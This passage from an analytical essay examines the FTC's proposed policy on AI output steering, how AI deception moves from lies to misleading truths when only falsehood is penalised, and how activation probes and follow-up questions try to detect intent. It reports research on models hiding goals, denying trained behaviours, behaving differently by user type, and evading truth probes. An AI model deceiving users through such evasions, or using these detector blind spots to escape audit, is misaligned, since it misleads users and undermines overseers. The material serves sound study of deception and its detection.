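According to the FTC (2026), AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits. Consumers reasonably believe them, and more than 90% of the time they accept answers without checking them. A company that secretly steers its system towards a different objective may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC focuses on undisclosed ideological objectives and on Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output.

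Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) reports that hallucinations resulting from technical limits do not by themselves raise a problem under the proposal, and neither do limits that a company imposes to prevent cyberattacks. A company can also avoid liability by prominently disclosing its objectives. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that fine print or a notice in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

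The FTC's proposal almost reverses Evans and colleagues' ban on negligent falsehoods. It would excuse a careless false answer about an engine but object to a hidden objective, even if every sentence the system produced was true. It also locates the deception in the company's description of its product rather than in the reply. The proposal would seem to cover a general-purpose chatbot that recommended one dealer's cars because the dealer had secretly paid for this. It fits the dealer's own sales assistant less well, because most buyers expect such an assistant to try to sell them a car.

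It is hard to prove from outside that a company has steered its AI's answers. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes that AI systems give different answers to the same question, and that the agency has no test to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Motive is formally irrelevant, but the FTC would still have to show that the company made a design choice. Proving that would require training records and internal messages, which the agency can demand but an ordinary auditor cannot.

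Sayyed supports the exemption for hallucinations and the principle that motive is irrelevant, but he objects that the FTC did not follow its own evidence rules. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are the kind of vague praise that the agency normally ignores. If consumers do take a specific promise from them, he argues, the agency should prove it with surveys, company by company. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they assume about how companies train the systems. They might well expect a balance between accuracy, safety and tone.

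That criticism is persuasive, and the FTC partly concedes its premise. In a passage quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the agency accepts that users may reasonably expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against succinctness, clarity and other goals. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for a privacy professionals' association, asks how accuracy would be measured. A model could be accurate because it reflects its training data, even if that data is skewed, or because the data reflects the world.

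The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the claim that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. If past lending records understate how reliably some group repays its loans, a developer who corrects for this is removing an error. An enforcer who knew only that the developer had adjusted the output could not tell whether the adjustment hid a fact or corrected an error.

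Others object to the government's role. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples of steering all run in one political direction, and that the FTC exempts undisclosed refusals made for safety reasons, even though these frustrate users just as much. Evans and colleagues feared this kind of capture under a truth standard, but here it has appeared under a deception standard.

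FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson defends the proposal as protection against "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". In its *Public Comment re* the proposal, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with parts of it and argues that state laws like Colorado's would violate developers' free speech. But the comment also describes OpenAI's decision to make a model less sycophantic as a subjective editorial decision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy is a neutral default from which companies depart.

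Sayyed suggests repairing the policy by limiting it to things that an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided specified data. The policy would then no longer cover advice, opinion or most questions of emphasis. Its scope would also be close to that of the FTC's AI cases so far, which mostly concern definite claims about products. Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that the tool was 53% accurate in testing.

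The theory is much easier to apply when the hidden fact is simple, as in a similar FTC proposal. Under the draft policy described in the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), a shop that secretly used customers' income or browsing history to set prices could be deceiving them. People could still dispute what consumers expected, but an investigator could establish from the pricing software whether the shop used the data. An investigator would have no comparable record to show that a chatbot had departed from "the best output possible".

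### What proof costs

The agencies and courts that decide whether statements are misleading mostly judge advertisements, which suit the task because everyone gets the same words and one survey covers the whole audience. Suppose a survey and the experts to defend it cost $100,000. That is one cent per viewer for a commercial with ten million viewers, but $100,000 for a reply that a chatbot wrote for one buyer. In Kaplow's cost model, the survey is one of the costs of applying an open-ended standard to a case.

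A reply that the assistant gives to many buyers is closer to an advertisement, and one survey could test how buyers understand it. In the plainest cases, an agency could rely on its own reading instead, as the FTC did with Kraft. This saves the cost of a survey, but courts ask whether the agency's reading was reasonable, so their approval is weak evidence that consumers understood the statement the same way. Nobody seems to have tested a large sample of such decisions with surveys.

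Cases about false or misleading statements can also take years. Kraft's disputed advertisements stopped running in 1987, and the appeal ended in 1992. The Supreme Court decided Thompson's case about seven years after his telephone calls. A developer may replace a chatbot several times in that period, so a verdict on one version would be useful mainly as guidance for later ones. To get faster results, regulators would have to test systems still in use, and they would need the conversation logs to do so.

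## What happens to deception when only falsehood is punished

The US Supreme Court overturned Samuel Bronston's perjury conviction because he had answered a question about his own bank accounts with a true, though misleading, statement about his company's. An AI system trained under a rule against false statements can likewise learn to mislead with true ones, even if it doesn't know the rule exists. Displacement is the shift of deception from penalised forms, such as false statements, to unpenalised ones. A literal-truth standard prevents most of the deception that used to rely on lies if little displacement occurs, but mainly changes the form of deception if a lot occurs.

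### Why a penalty on lies moves effort elsewhere

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a general version of this problem in 1991. If an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, a worker may neglect the part that is hard to measure. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test results may get better results but less curious students. Penalties can distort effort in the same way.

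Suppose 100 buyers ask the car assistant about a car that has had two engine repairs, and the dealer makes $1,000 on each sale. The figures in the table are invented.

| Reply to the question about engine trouble | Buyers who buy | Profit per question without a penalty | Profit per question if a lie costs $60 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, never" | 50 | $500 | $440 |
| "That car passed its inspection in March" | 45 | $450 | $450 |
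| An account of both repairs | 20 | $200 | $200 |

If training rewards profit, the assistant will tend to learn whichever reply earns most, which is the lie when there is no penalty. A 1% chance of a $6,000 fine costs $60 per lie on average, which is enough to make the inspection reply more profitable. Raising the fine to $6 million would have no further effect, because the assistant would already have stopped lying.

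An auditor who counts false answers to this question would see the rate fall from 100% to zero. But if the 20 buyers who would buy after a full account would also buy after the other replies, the lie deceived 30 people into buying and the inspection reply deceives 25, so sales that depend on deception have fallen by only a sixth. A literal-truth standard imposes no penalty on the inspection reply, which would have to cost the dealer more than $250 for the full account to become the most profitable reply.

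Critics of truthfulness standards compare them to training the chess program AlphaZero never to give checkmate with its queen. Its opponents would lose as often as before, in different ways. Removing 95% of an AI system's methods of manipulation may likewise achieve little if the system can use the remaining 5% much more often. The critics expect those to include stories, emotional appeals, hints, and false claims that aren't quite bad enough to count as negligent. The car assistant could tell an anxious buyer about a driver who hesitated over a similar car and missed out on it, without claiming anything about this engine.

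Penalizing falsehood pushes a system towards subtler deception only if the system has an incentive to mislead. A public library's chatbot gains nothing by giving the wrong opening hours, so a penalty for doing so won't have this effect. The critics expect such incentives to be common, because most tasks include some situations where misleading the user improves the system's performance.

Even with such an incentive, a penalty on lies could also reduce other deception. Holmström and Milgrom's problem arises when two activities compete for the same effort. If a developer responds to the penalty by training the assistant to read the service history before every answer, the assistant may give fewer false answers and more full accounts.

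Displacement can also happen among falsehoods, because Evans and colleagues would penalise severe ones much more heavily than mild ones. Critics give an example in which a large error and a small one cause the same expected harm, since people notice the large error more easily. The two errors start out equally likely, and halving the chance of one doubles the chance of the other. If the penalty for the large error is four times as high, a developer who wants to minimise penalties will halve the chance of the large error. Total expected harm then rises from 2 units to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The critics admit that such an exact trade-off is unlikely, but a penalty based on severity instead of harm will generally leave some harm that the developer has no reason to prevent.

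### When certification raises trust

Certification may also make users trust a system more. That makes them more vulnerable to falsehoods the certifier missed and to misleading truths, which it never checked for.

Suppose a lie would move a completely trusting user's belief 10 points away from the truth, and a misleading truth would move it 8 points. If the user's trust is 0.5, the belief moves half as far. Before the standard applies, the system lies, and the expected harm is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The standard then makes the system replace its lies with misleading truths, and certification raises trust to 0.7. The expected harm rises to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, although the system no longer says anything false.

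Enforcement reduces harm in this model only if trust grows by a smaller factor than the ratio of a lie's effectiveness to a misleading truth's. Here that ratio is 10 / 8 = 1.25, so enforcement helps if trust stays below 0.625. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harm without enforcement | Harm with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5 | 5.6 |
| Certification leaves trust at 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
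| Trust rises only to 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 |
| A misleading truth moves belief by 5 points instead of 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| A quarter of the lies give way to plain answers | 5 | 4.2 |
| One reply in ten is still a lie | 5 | 5.74 |
| Trust starts at 0.9 and rises to 0.95 | 9 | 7.6 |

Trust can't go above 1, so it can't rise much if users already trust the system, as the last row shows. With these shifts in belief, enforcement always reduces harm if trust starts above 0.8. By the FTC's figure, consumers accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them, which suggests that many users may already be above that level. But accepting an answer isn't quite the same as believing it, and people may check more carefully before buying a car.

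The effect of enforcement also depends on the displacement ratio, the share of prevented lies that misleading truths replace. The rest become plain answers. In the original example, enforcement reduces harm if the ratio is below 5 / 5.6, or about 0.89. Even with the full increase in trust, the standard only has to turn slightly more than one in ten prevented lies into plain answers to reduce harm.

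The model also leaves out the benefits of trust. Suppose that 10 of a system's 100 replies mislead, and each of the other 90 would move a completely trusting user 2 points closer to the truth. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2 × 2 × 90 = 36 points of benefit and 10 × 0.6 = 6 points of harm. Critics reply that too little trust tends to correct itself, because people and companies lose money by ignoring a useful system, while too much trust can last. A system that misleads only in the most important conversations could also do far more harm than an estimate based on averages would predict.

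Obvious lies can protect users by making them suspicious. Critics describe a possible case in which lies are quick and easy to spot, while misleading truths work slowly and go unnoticed. A ban on lies would then remove the deception that alerts users and leave the subtler kind. The critics also consider whether users who see a system state facts reliably but dodge awkward questions would learn that AI systems mislead people when it is advantageous, but they doubt that most users would.

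### What people do when they can avoid lying

Experiments with people give some idea of the displacement ratio, although most of them made evasion available and did not punish lying.

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, had pairs of participants play a game about contributing to a shared project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. When the value was intermediate, both players earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who held back while the leader contributed earned 100. The leader therefore had a reason to contribute and make the follower think the value was high.

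Some leaders could send only a precise message, such as "the value is high". Others could also name several values or send a blank message. Across the two versions, 64 participants played 21 rounds each. The table gives the leaders' messages when the value was intermediate.

| Leader's message | Only precise messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and false | 72% | 32% |
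| Precise and true | 28% | 28% |
| Vague or blank | Not available | 40% |

Precise lies were 40 percentage points less common when leaders could be vague, but vague messages accounted for the whole drop, and leaders were no more likely to tell the plain truth. On these figures the displacement ratio is about 1, although up to a quarter of the vague messages may also have been false (for example, "low or high").

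The experiment shows less about whether vagueness deceives people. After the leader contributed and said the value was "intermediate or high", followers contributed 71% of the time, compared with 87% after "high". But they also contributed 74% of the time after the leader admitted the value was intermediate, so they seem to have mostly ignored the messages. Nearly a third of the messages were precise lies even when leaders could be vague. Serra-Garcia and colleagues did not penalise lies, so the experiment also can't show whether a fine would have made those leaders vague or honest.

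Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied a game closer to perfect enforcement. Senders wanted receivers to overestimate a hidden value and could disclose any range that contained it, so their messages couldn't be false. If the value was 60 out of 100, a sender could say "between 60 and 100". According to an earlier version of *Spin Doctors*, senders chose ranges that ruled out lower values but extended upwards, and these ranges systematically misled some receivers. Requiring precise messages made them easier to interpret but led to less disclosure. A literal-truth standard can thus leave room for a good deal of deception, but no version of the game let senders lie, so it doesn't show how much more deception there would have been without the constraint.

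People may prefer evasion because lying feels worse. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, ran three experiments with 3,615 participants in total. A sender saw that the correct answer was "Blue" but earned more if the receiver chose "Red". Each sender could tell the truth or use the one kind of deception available to them: a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth or silence. Senders deceived less often when their only deceptive option was a direct lie than when it was a partial truth or silence, even though they expected direct lies, if anything, to work better.

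In another version, senders knew that the receiver would later learn what they had done. This shrank the gap between direct lies and evasions, but senders still used partial truths more than direct lies. Alempaki and colleagues explain these choices with four psychological costs of trying to create a false belief, saying something false, influencing someone to act against their own interests, and looking dishonest. A literal-truth standard gives an AI system the equivalent of only the cost of saying something false. If people who feel all four costs still use evasions, a system that faces only one has more reason to use them.

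Their results on receivers are more favorable to a literal-truth standard. Direct lies convinced more receivers than any evasion did, and partial truths convinced more than silence or claimed ignorance. This supports the assumption in the trust example that a misleading truth persuades people less than a lie. But the total damage also depends on how often people use each kind of deception. In a hypothetical case where 40% of senders evade and convince half of their receivers, they mislead 20% of all receivers, while if 25% lie and convince 70%, they mislead only 17.5%. Alempaki and colleagues did find that evasion could sometimes cost participants more than direct lying.

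In these experiments, each sender had only one way to deceive, so nobody could switch from lying to evasion. The results show which kinds of deception people find easier to use, but they are only indirect evidence of what people would do if someone banned the most obvious kind.

Reputation works more like enforcement, because people who get caught lose future business. *The Way People Lie in Markets* describes a repeated game in which the less informed player could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When players could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. An earlier version of the paper reports instead that reputation made detectable lies less frequent and had no effect on deniable ones. If the earlier version is right, the displacement ratio was 0 and reputation reduced the total number of lies. The published result implies a higher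 ratio and a smaller benefit.

Both kinds of statement in that game were lies, so the game is better evidence about enforcement that misses some falsehoods than about misleading truths. A car dealer's assistant under similar pressure might stop saying "The engine has never had trouble", which the service history contradicts, and start saying "Nobody has towed with this car", which hardly anyone can check.

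*What happens in vagueness* describes a game in which one player could recruit another to take money from a third. When a "cop" was watching for wrongdoing, the first player was more likely to send a vague message, such as "Some things are better left unsaid", and this usually still worked. In a second experiment, players wrote their own messages, and these were also vaguer when the cop was watching. The vague messages weren't meant to deceive the accomplice, who had to understand them. So people can adapt their wording to a monitor without losing much of its effect on the intended listener, which is a problem for any audit that judges only the words.

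### What AI systems have done

There is much more evidence that AI systems mislead people than that they switch methods of deception when one method is penalised. In their survey of deception benchmarks, Shi and colleagues cite negotiations in which models hid their true preferences to get a better deal. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against each other for contracts and deceived in more than 84% of cases, even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more densely deceptive, with GPT-5's score rising from 0.64 to 0.78, but didn't help them win. Neither result shows what the agents would have done if they had been penalised for lying.

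The clearest evidence of switching between methods of deception comes from an experiment without penalties. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put AI agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could talk freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The researchers varied whether the agents' goals were aligned, competitive or mixed, and collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

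Earlier tests found that models planned their deception in private before making false public commitments. In this simulation, between 61% and 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead. The researchers conclude that planned deception shifts from false commitments to selective withholding when models can stay silent.

An auditor who checked only messages would be misled about these agents. Of the messages sent by agents with aligned goals, 28.65% were deceptive, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents, so the competitive agents look more honest. But they talked less and hoarded resources. Among rounds that the researchers classified as planned or impulsive deception, about 80% were planned for competitive agents and 19% for aligned ones.

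These agents could stay silent, and the prompts didn't penalise false messages. The experiment therefore supports one part of the displacement argument, that AI agents will withhold information when they can. It doesn't show that punishing falsehood would make them withhold more.

Another simulation gives some reason to doubt that a prohibition always moves deception into subtler forms. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about sustainability declared their next intended action, and the researchers compared each declaration with what the agent did next. The share of dishonest declarations was 44% when agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. The researchers attribute almost all of the difference to "diversion", an evasive form of deception that accounted for 17% of declarations without permission and 34% with it.

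Diversion was half as common without permission as with it, whereas it should have been more common if withholding permission had displaced deception into evasion. The agents may have interpreted the instruction as discouraging any kind of deception. That is encouraging for plain-language rules for AI systems, but it may not apply to training. A model that loses reward only when a checker finds a false statement gets no signal that evasion is also unwelcome.

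A direct test would train three copies of the same sales model. One would earn reward only for sales, another would also lose reward for false statements, and a third would lose reward for leaving simulated buyers with false beliefs, using a measure like Abdulhai and colleagues' belief misalignment. Researchers would then compare how often each copy stated falsehoods and misleading truths, and how inaccurate human buyers' beliefs were afterward.

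If lies fell from 30 to 5 per 100 conversations and misleading truths rose from 10 to 25, the displacement ratio would be 0.6 (15 more misleading truths divided by 25 fewer lies). The researchers could measure the effect of trust in the same experiment by telling a random half of the buyers that the model was certified truthful.

### How much harm a ban would still prevent

Evans and colleagues still expect a ban on severe falsehoods to prevent much of the harm, largely because users can ask follow-up questions. They call it "truthfulness amplification" to ask a mostly truthful system whether something it said earlier was misleading. Jones and Bergen call the method promising and give the example of asking a system whether someone who researched a claim for a day would change their mind about it.

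If the inspection reply was misleading, a literally truthful assistant can't safely deny it, because the denial would be false. In the trust example, enforcement reduces harm below its original level if more than about 11% of users ask whether a reply was misleading and get a straight answer.

But follow-up questions do much less to change the dealer's incentives. Suppose every buyer who catches the assistant misleading them refuses to buy. If a share f of buyers ask a follow-up, the inspection reply earns $450 × (1 − f) per question, compared with $200 for a full account, so it remains more profitable until about 56% of buyers ask. If buyers who get a straight answer to their follow-up behave like buyers who heard about both repairs at the start, the dealer loses nothing by trying the misleading reply first.

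Certification could also lead users to ask fewer follow-up questions, since they have less reason to question a system they trust. Users also have to know what to ask. A buyer worried about the engine can ask about repairs, but she won't ask whether a story about a hesitant driver was meant to hurry her.

Personal information about users makes deception harder to catch. A system that knows little about a user can't always avoid misleading her, because it doesn't know what she will infer. With more information it can avoid this, but it can also predict whether she will ask follow-up questions, and give misleading replies only to people who won't. Critics therefore think that once systems are deployed, follow-up questions will work best against those that have little information about each user.

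Follow-up questions look more promising as part of certification, where trained testers can ask them after every reply. A tester could ask the car assistant whether a fair-minded auditor would find its last answer misleading, and count a wrong "no" as a false statement. This would extend a literal-truth standard to some misleading truths, but the certifier could call the "no" false only after deciding that the original answer was misleading. For the replies she tests, she would need the kind of evidence that the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

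The harm a ban would prevent also depends on why systems make false statements. Suppose that half of 100 units of harm comes from careless errors and half from systems with an incentive to mislead. The standard prevents 80% of the careless harm, but the increase in trust from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the remainder by 1.4, leaving 14 units. The other 50 units rise to 56, as in the trust example. Total harm falls from 100 to 70, which fits Evans and colleagues' prediction of a significant reduction. If systems with an incentive to mislead cause 80 of the 100 units, the total falls only to about 95.

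## Whether evidence from inside a model could show intent

A ban on falsehoods does less good against systems that gain by misleading people, and a transcript rarely shows whether a system is one of them. Investigators who suspect a person of deception infer her intent from what she stood to gain, her emails, and her colleagues' accounts. They may be able to examine a language model more directly, because anyone with enough access can record the calculations behind each word it produces. Researchers have used such recordings to build several kinds of lie detector, but most of them test for something other than intent.

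### What a detector could look for

Suppose the car assistant retrieves the service history, which lists both engine repairs, and then replies that the car passed its inspection in March. An auditor with access to the model could look for evidence that the assistant knew its reply was false, expected the reply to create a false belief, or aimed to deceive.

| Target | What the auditor would have to find | What it would show about the inspection reply |
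|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The assistant represents its own statement as false | Nothing, because the statement is true |
| Expected false belief | The assistant represents the buyer as likely to conclude that the engine has been fine | The assistant could foresee that the reply would mislead her |
| Deceptive aim | The assistant gives this reply because it will lead her to that conclusion | The assistant meant to mislead her |

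An assistant can expect a listener to form a false belief without intending it. If the law required every sales assistant to state the inspection date, an assistant might comply while expecting some buyers to infer too much from it. Under definitions of deception that require intent, showing deception therefore takes evidence that the assistant aimed to create the false belief, not only that it expected the belief to form.

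Most detectors target knowing falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* and the other main studies of lie detection do so by design, because researchers can label a falsehood much more easily than an intent to deceive.

### How researchers train a probe

While a model processes text, each part of it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes some of these numbers and turns them into a score. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, trained probes on an existing set of 6,322 short statements from Wikipedia, half of which its creators had altered to make them false. After holding back 105 statements, Berger proceeded as follows:

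1. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) from every attention head, a component that lets the model draw on earlier words.
2. For each head, train a simple classifier on 60% of the statements to tell the true ones from the false ones.
3. Try these classifiers on another 20% of the statements and keep the ten heads that gave the best results.
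4. Train a final classifier on those ten heads together, and test it on the remaining 20%.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For example, a probe that reads two activations, 1.5 and 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, computes a total of 2.2 and a score of about 0.90.

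That score means the activations look more like those for the false training statements than those for the true ones. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that the model is lying, because the model only read the training statements, which somebody else wrote, and wasn't trying to make anyone believe them.

To turn a probe's scores into verdicts, somebody has to choose a cut-off. One method is to run the probe on ordinary, harmless replies and set the cut-off so that it flags 1% of them. This step is easy to get wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated a well-known 2025 experiment that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

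### Misleading answers that truth probes miss

Berger tested whether such probes would miss deception that contains no false statement. The experiments used 97 questions and three small open models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Each question had an honest answer, a false answer and one that was misleading but not false. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

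Berger first told the models to mislead without saying anything false and showed them two examples. Google's Gemma chose the misleading answer to 74 of the 97 questions and Meta's Llama to 67, while random guessing would give about 32. The Mistral model chose it 22 times and the honest answer 46 times. Gemma also chose the misleading answer more often than chance when it was shown no examples.

Berger then ran all three answers to each question through the models and recorded how often a truth probe flagged them. Some probes were trained on bare statements, and others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue.

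| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Probes trained on bare statements flagged far fewer misleading answers than lies, so a system that switched from lying to misleading would often get past them. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap for all three models. Berger suggests the dialogue probes may have picked up something about how the answer functions in a conversation, as well as whether it is true.

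A simpler explanation is that these probes learned to flag answers that don't fit the question. For example, the sentence about predators doesn't say what a hippopotamus eats. Berger's test set had no harmless digressions, so it can't show whether the probes would flag those too. If they would, a probe might flag the inspection reply but might equally flag an offer of a test drive in reply to a buyer's question about the engine.

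These results also provide little evidence about intent, because the models in the probe experiment processed answers Berger had written instead of choosing their own. A probe gave an answer the same score whether or not the model would have chosen it. Berger acknowledges a related limit in the other experiment, where the models may have been playing a role or reacting to cues in the prompt without any strategy.

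### Probing what the model expects the listener to believe

Berger proposes looking for second-order beliefs, meaning a model's representations of what somebody else believes. An auditor would train one probe to read what the model represents as true and another to read its representation of the listener's beliefs. A reply would count as deceptive if the model represented it as giving the listener a false belief. Berger cites earlier research finding that language models represent other agents' beliefs.

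Examining how the assistant represents the buyer's beliefs would suit the inspection reply better than a truth probe. The auditor could check whether the assistant internally represented the buyer as less likely to suspect engine trouble after the reply than before it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a realistic sales conversation.

Even a reliable result would show only that the assistant expected the buyer to form a false belief. To show an aim, the auditor would also need evidence that this expectation affected the reply. One approach would be to alter the part of the model that represents the buyer's beliefs and see whether the assistant then gave a plain answer. Berger warns that such representations may play no causal role in deception. If so, a probe could read them accurately and still reveal nothing about why the assistant replied as it did.

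### Follow-up questions

Truth probes may still help with misleading truths if the auditor asks the right question afterwards. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests that an auditor could question the model about what it has just done and apply a detector of knowing falsehoods to its answers. After the inspection reply, she could ask, "Did you leave out anything in the service history that bears on the buyer's question?" The inspection reply was true, but "No" would be a false answer that the probe could detect.

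This resembles truthfulness amplification, except that the auditor doesn't depend on an honest answer. *Telling FIBS* goes further by supplying the model's answer. It adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserts "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply, and subtracts one probe score from the other, which removes much of the effect of the surrounding conversation.

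They tested this on AI agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside the user's. With Qwen's largest model as the agent and false alarms held to 1%, their best probe flagged more of the steps the agent took after the secret task began than a separate AI monitor that read the transcript, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The test concerned sabotage, not sales talk, but a model can also be asked about an omission. The method would fail if the assistant had learned to mention inspections without representing the repairs as something it was leaving out.

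Cooney and colleagues tested two other detectors that rely on follow-up questions. Their own reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" An older one asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and runs a classifier on the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" for each. It needs access to those probabilities but not to the model's activations.

An auditor can also ask the model whether it lied and rely on its answer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that this worked very well for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and hardly at all for small models. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character when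 asked about its own conduct.

### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning can come closest to direct evidence of an aim. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained held the hidden belief that its user was female. When a user asked what gender it thought they were, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then told the user that it had no such information. An auditor who found similar reasoning in the car assistant's logs, such as a plan to mention the inspection so that the buyer wouldn't ask about repairs, would hardly need a probe.

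Often there is no such plan to find. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, but point out that relying on it means counting every unwritten deception as honest. More capable models may manage complicated deception without writing anything down. Written reasoning can also give the wrong explanation. Hopkins and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the starred answer was always correct, then put a star beside one answer to a new question. Models sometimes picked the starred answer when it was wrong and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. If so, the explanation would mislead an auditor about the model's motives even though the model is concealing nothing.

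### How well the detectors work

Detectors do well when researchers instruct a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, and all four worked better on the more capable ones. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations or underperforming at mathematics, and to deny it. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

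| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another AI model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates the detector's ability, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning.

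Part of the drop comes from the cut-off. Both probes still ranked a trained lie above an honest reply about 75% of the time, so a better cut-off would have recovered some accuracy. But an auditor facing an unfamiliar system has no set of known lies for choosing a cut-off.

A model trained to say false things may not be lying, because it may have come to believe them. Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in tasks that needed it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. One of their Qwen versions used the trained gender in 60% of cases and the other in 78%, compared with 49% for a comparable model from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collection of test lies. *Liars' Bench* had reported that two families of detector scored close to chance in many settings. Cooney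 and colleagues think results from earlier trained models are hard to interpret, because many of those models may not have held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying.

*Telling FIBS* later got much better results on some of the same models, using larger probes that read activations from many layers and words at once and were trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. On five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the probes ranked a false denial above a true one between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. Some pairs of denials were almost identical in wording, and only the model's training made one of them a lie. These pairs show the clearest advantage of looking inside a model, because no reader of the transcripts could have told the two denials apart.

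Three qualifications apply. The researchers kept only the lies that a reader of the model's written reasoning had also flagged, although the probe was not given that reasoning. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to a confession and a denial worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8%. The probe scored only 63% on the model that underperforms at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal in that context. More generally, when a probe and a label disagree, either could be wrong.

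One of their trained models steered business customers towards a fictional computing company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with free users. It denied having this goal when asked. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. A certifier who tested the model only as a free user would therefore find almost nothing, even with a good probe.

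Detectors also tend to learn the particular kind of lie they trained on. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) to say whether they had lied. These models ranked lies above honest replies 95% of the time for kinds of lie they had trained on, but only about 70% to 75% of the time for new kinds. EleutherAI later ran five of its probes from the July lie-detection contest on a wider collection of deceptive replies. Each probe did very well on at least one data set, but on at least one other it tended to score deceptive replies lower than honest ones.

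*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. It recommends matching probes to the expected type of deception, which often improves results. A company worried about one particular abuse can do this, but an outside auditor usually has to find out whether there is any deception and, if so, what type.

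### Why nobody has a good test set for intent

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet tell whether any detector finds strategic deception, because they lack examples they can confidently label. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door to be let out to play because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. All of them cause false beliefs, but only the poker player's conduct is clearly strategic.

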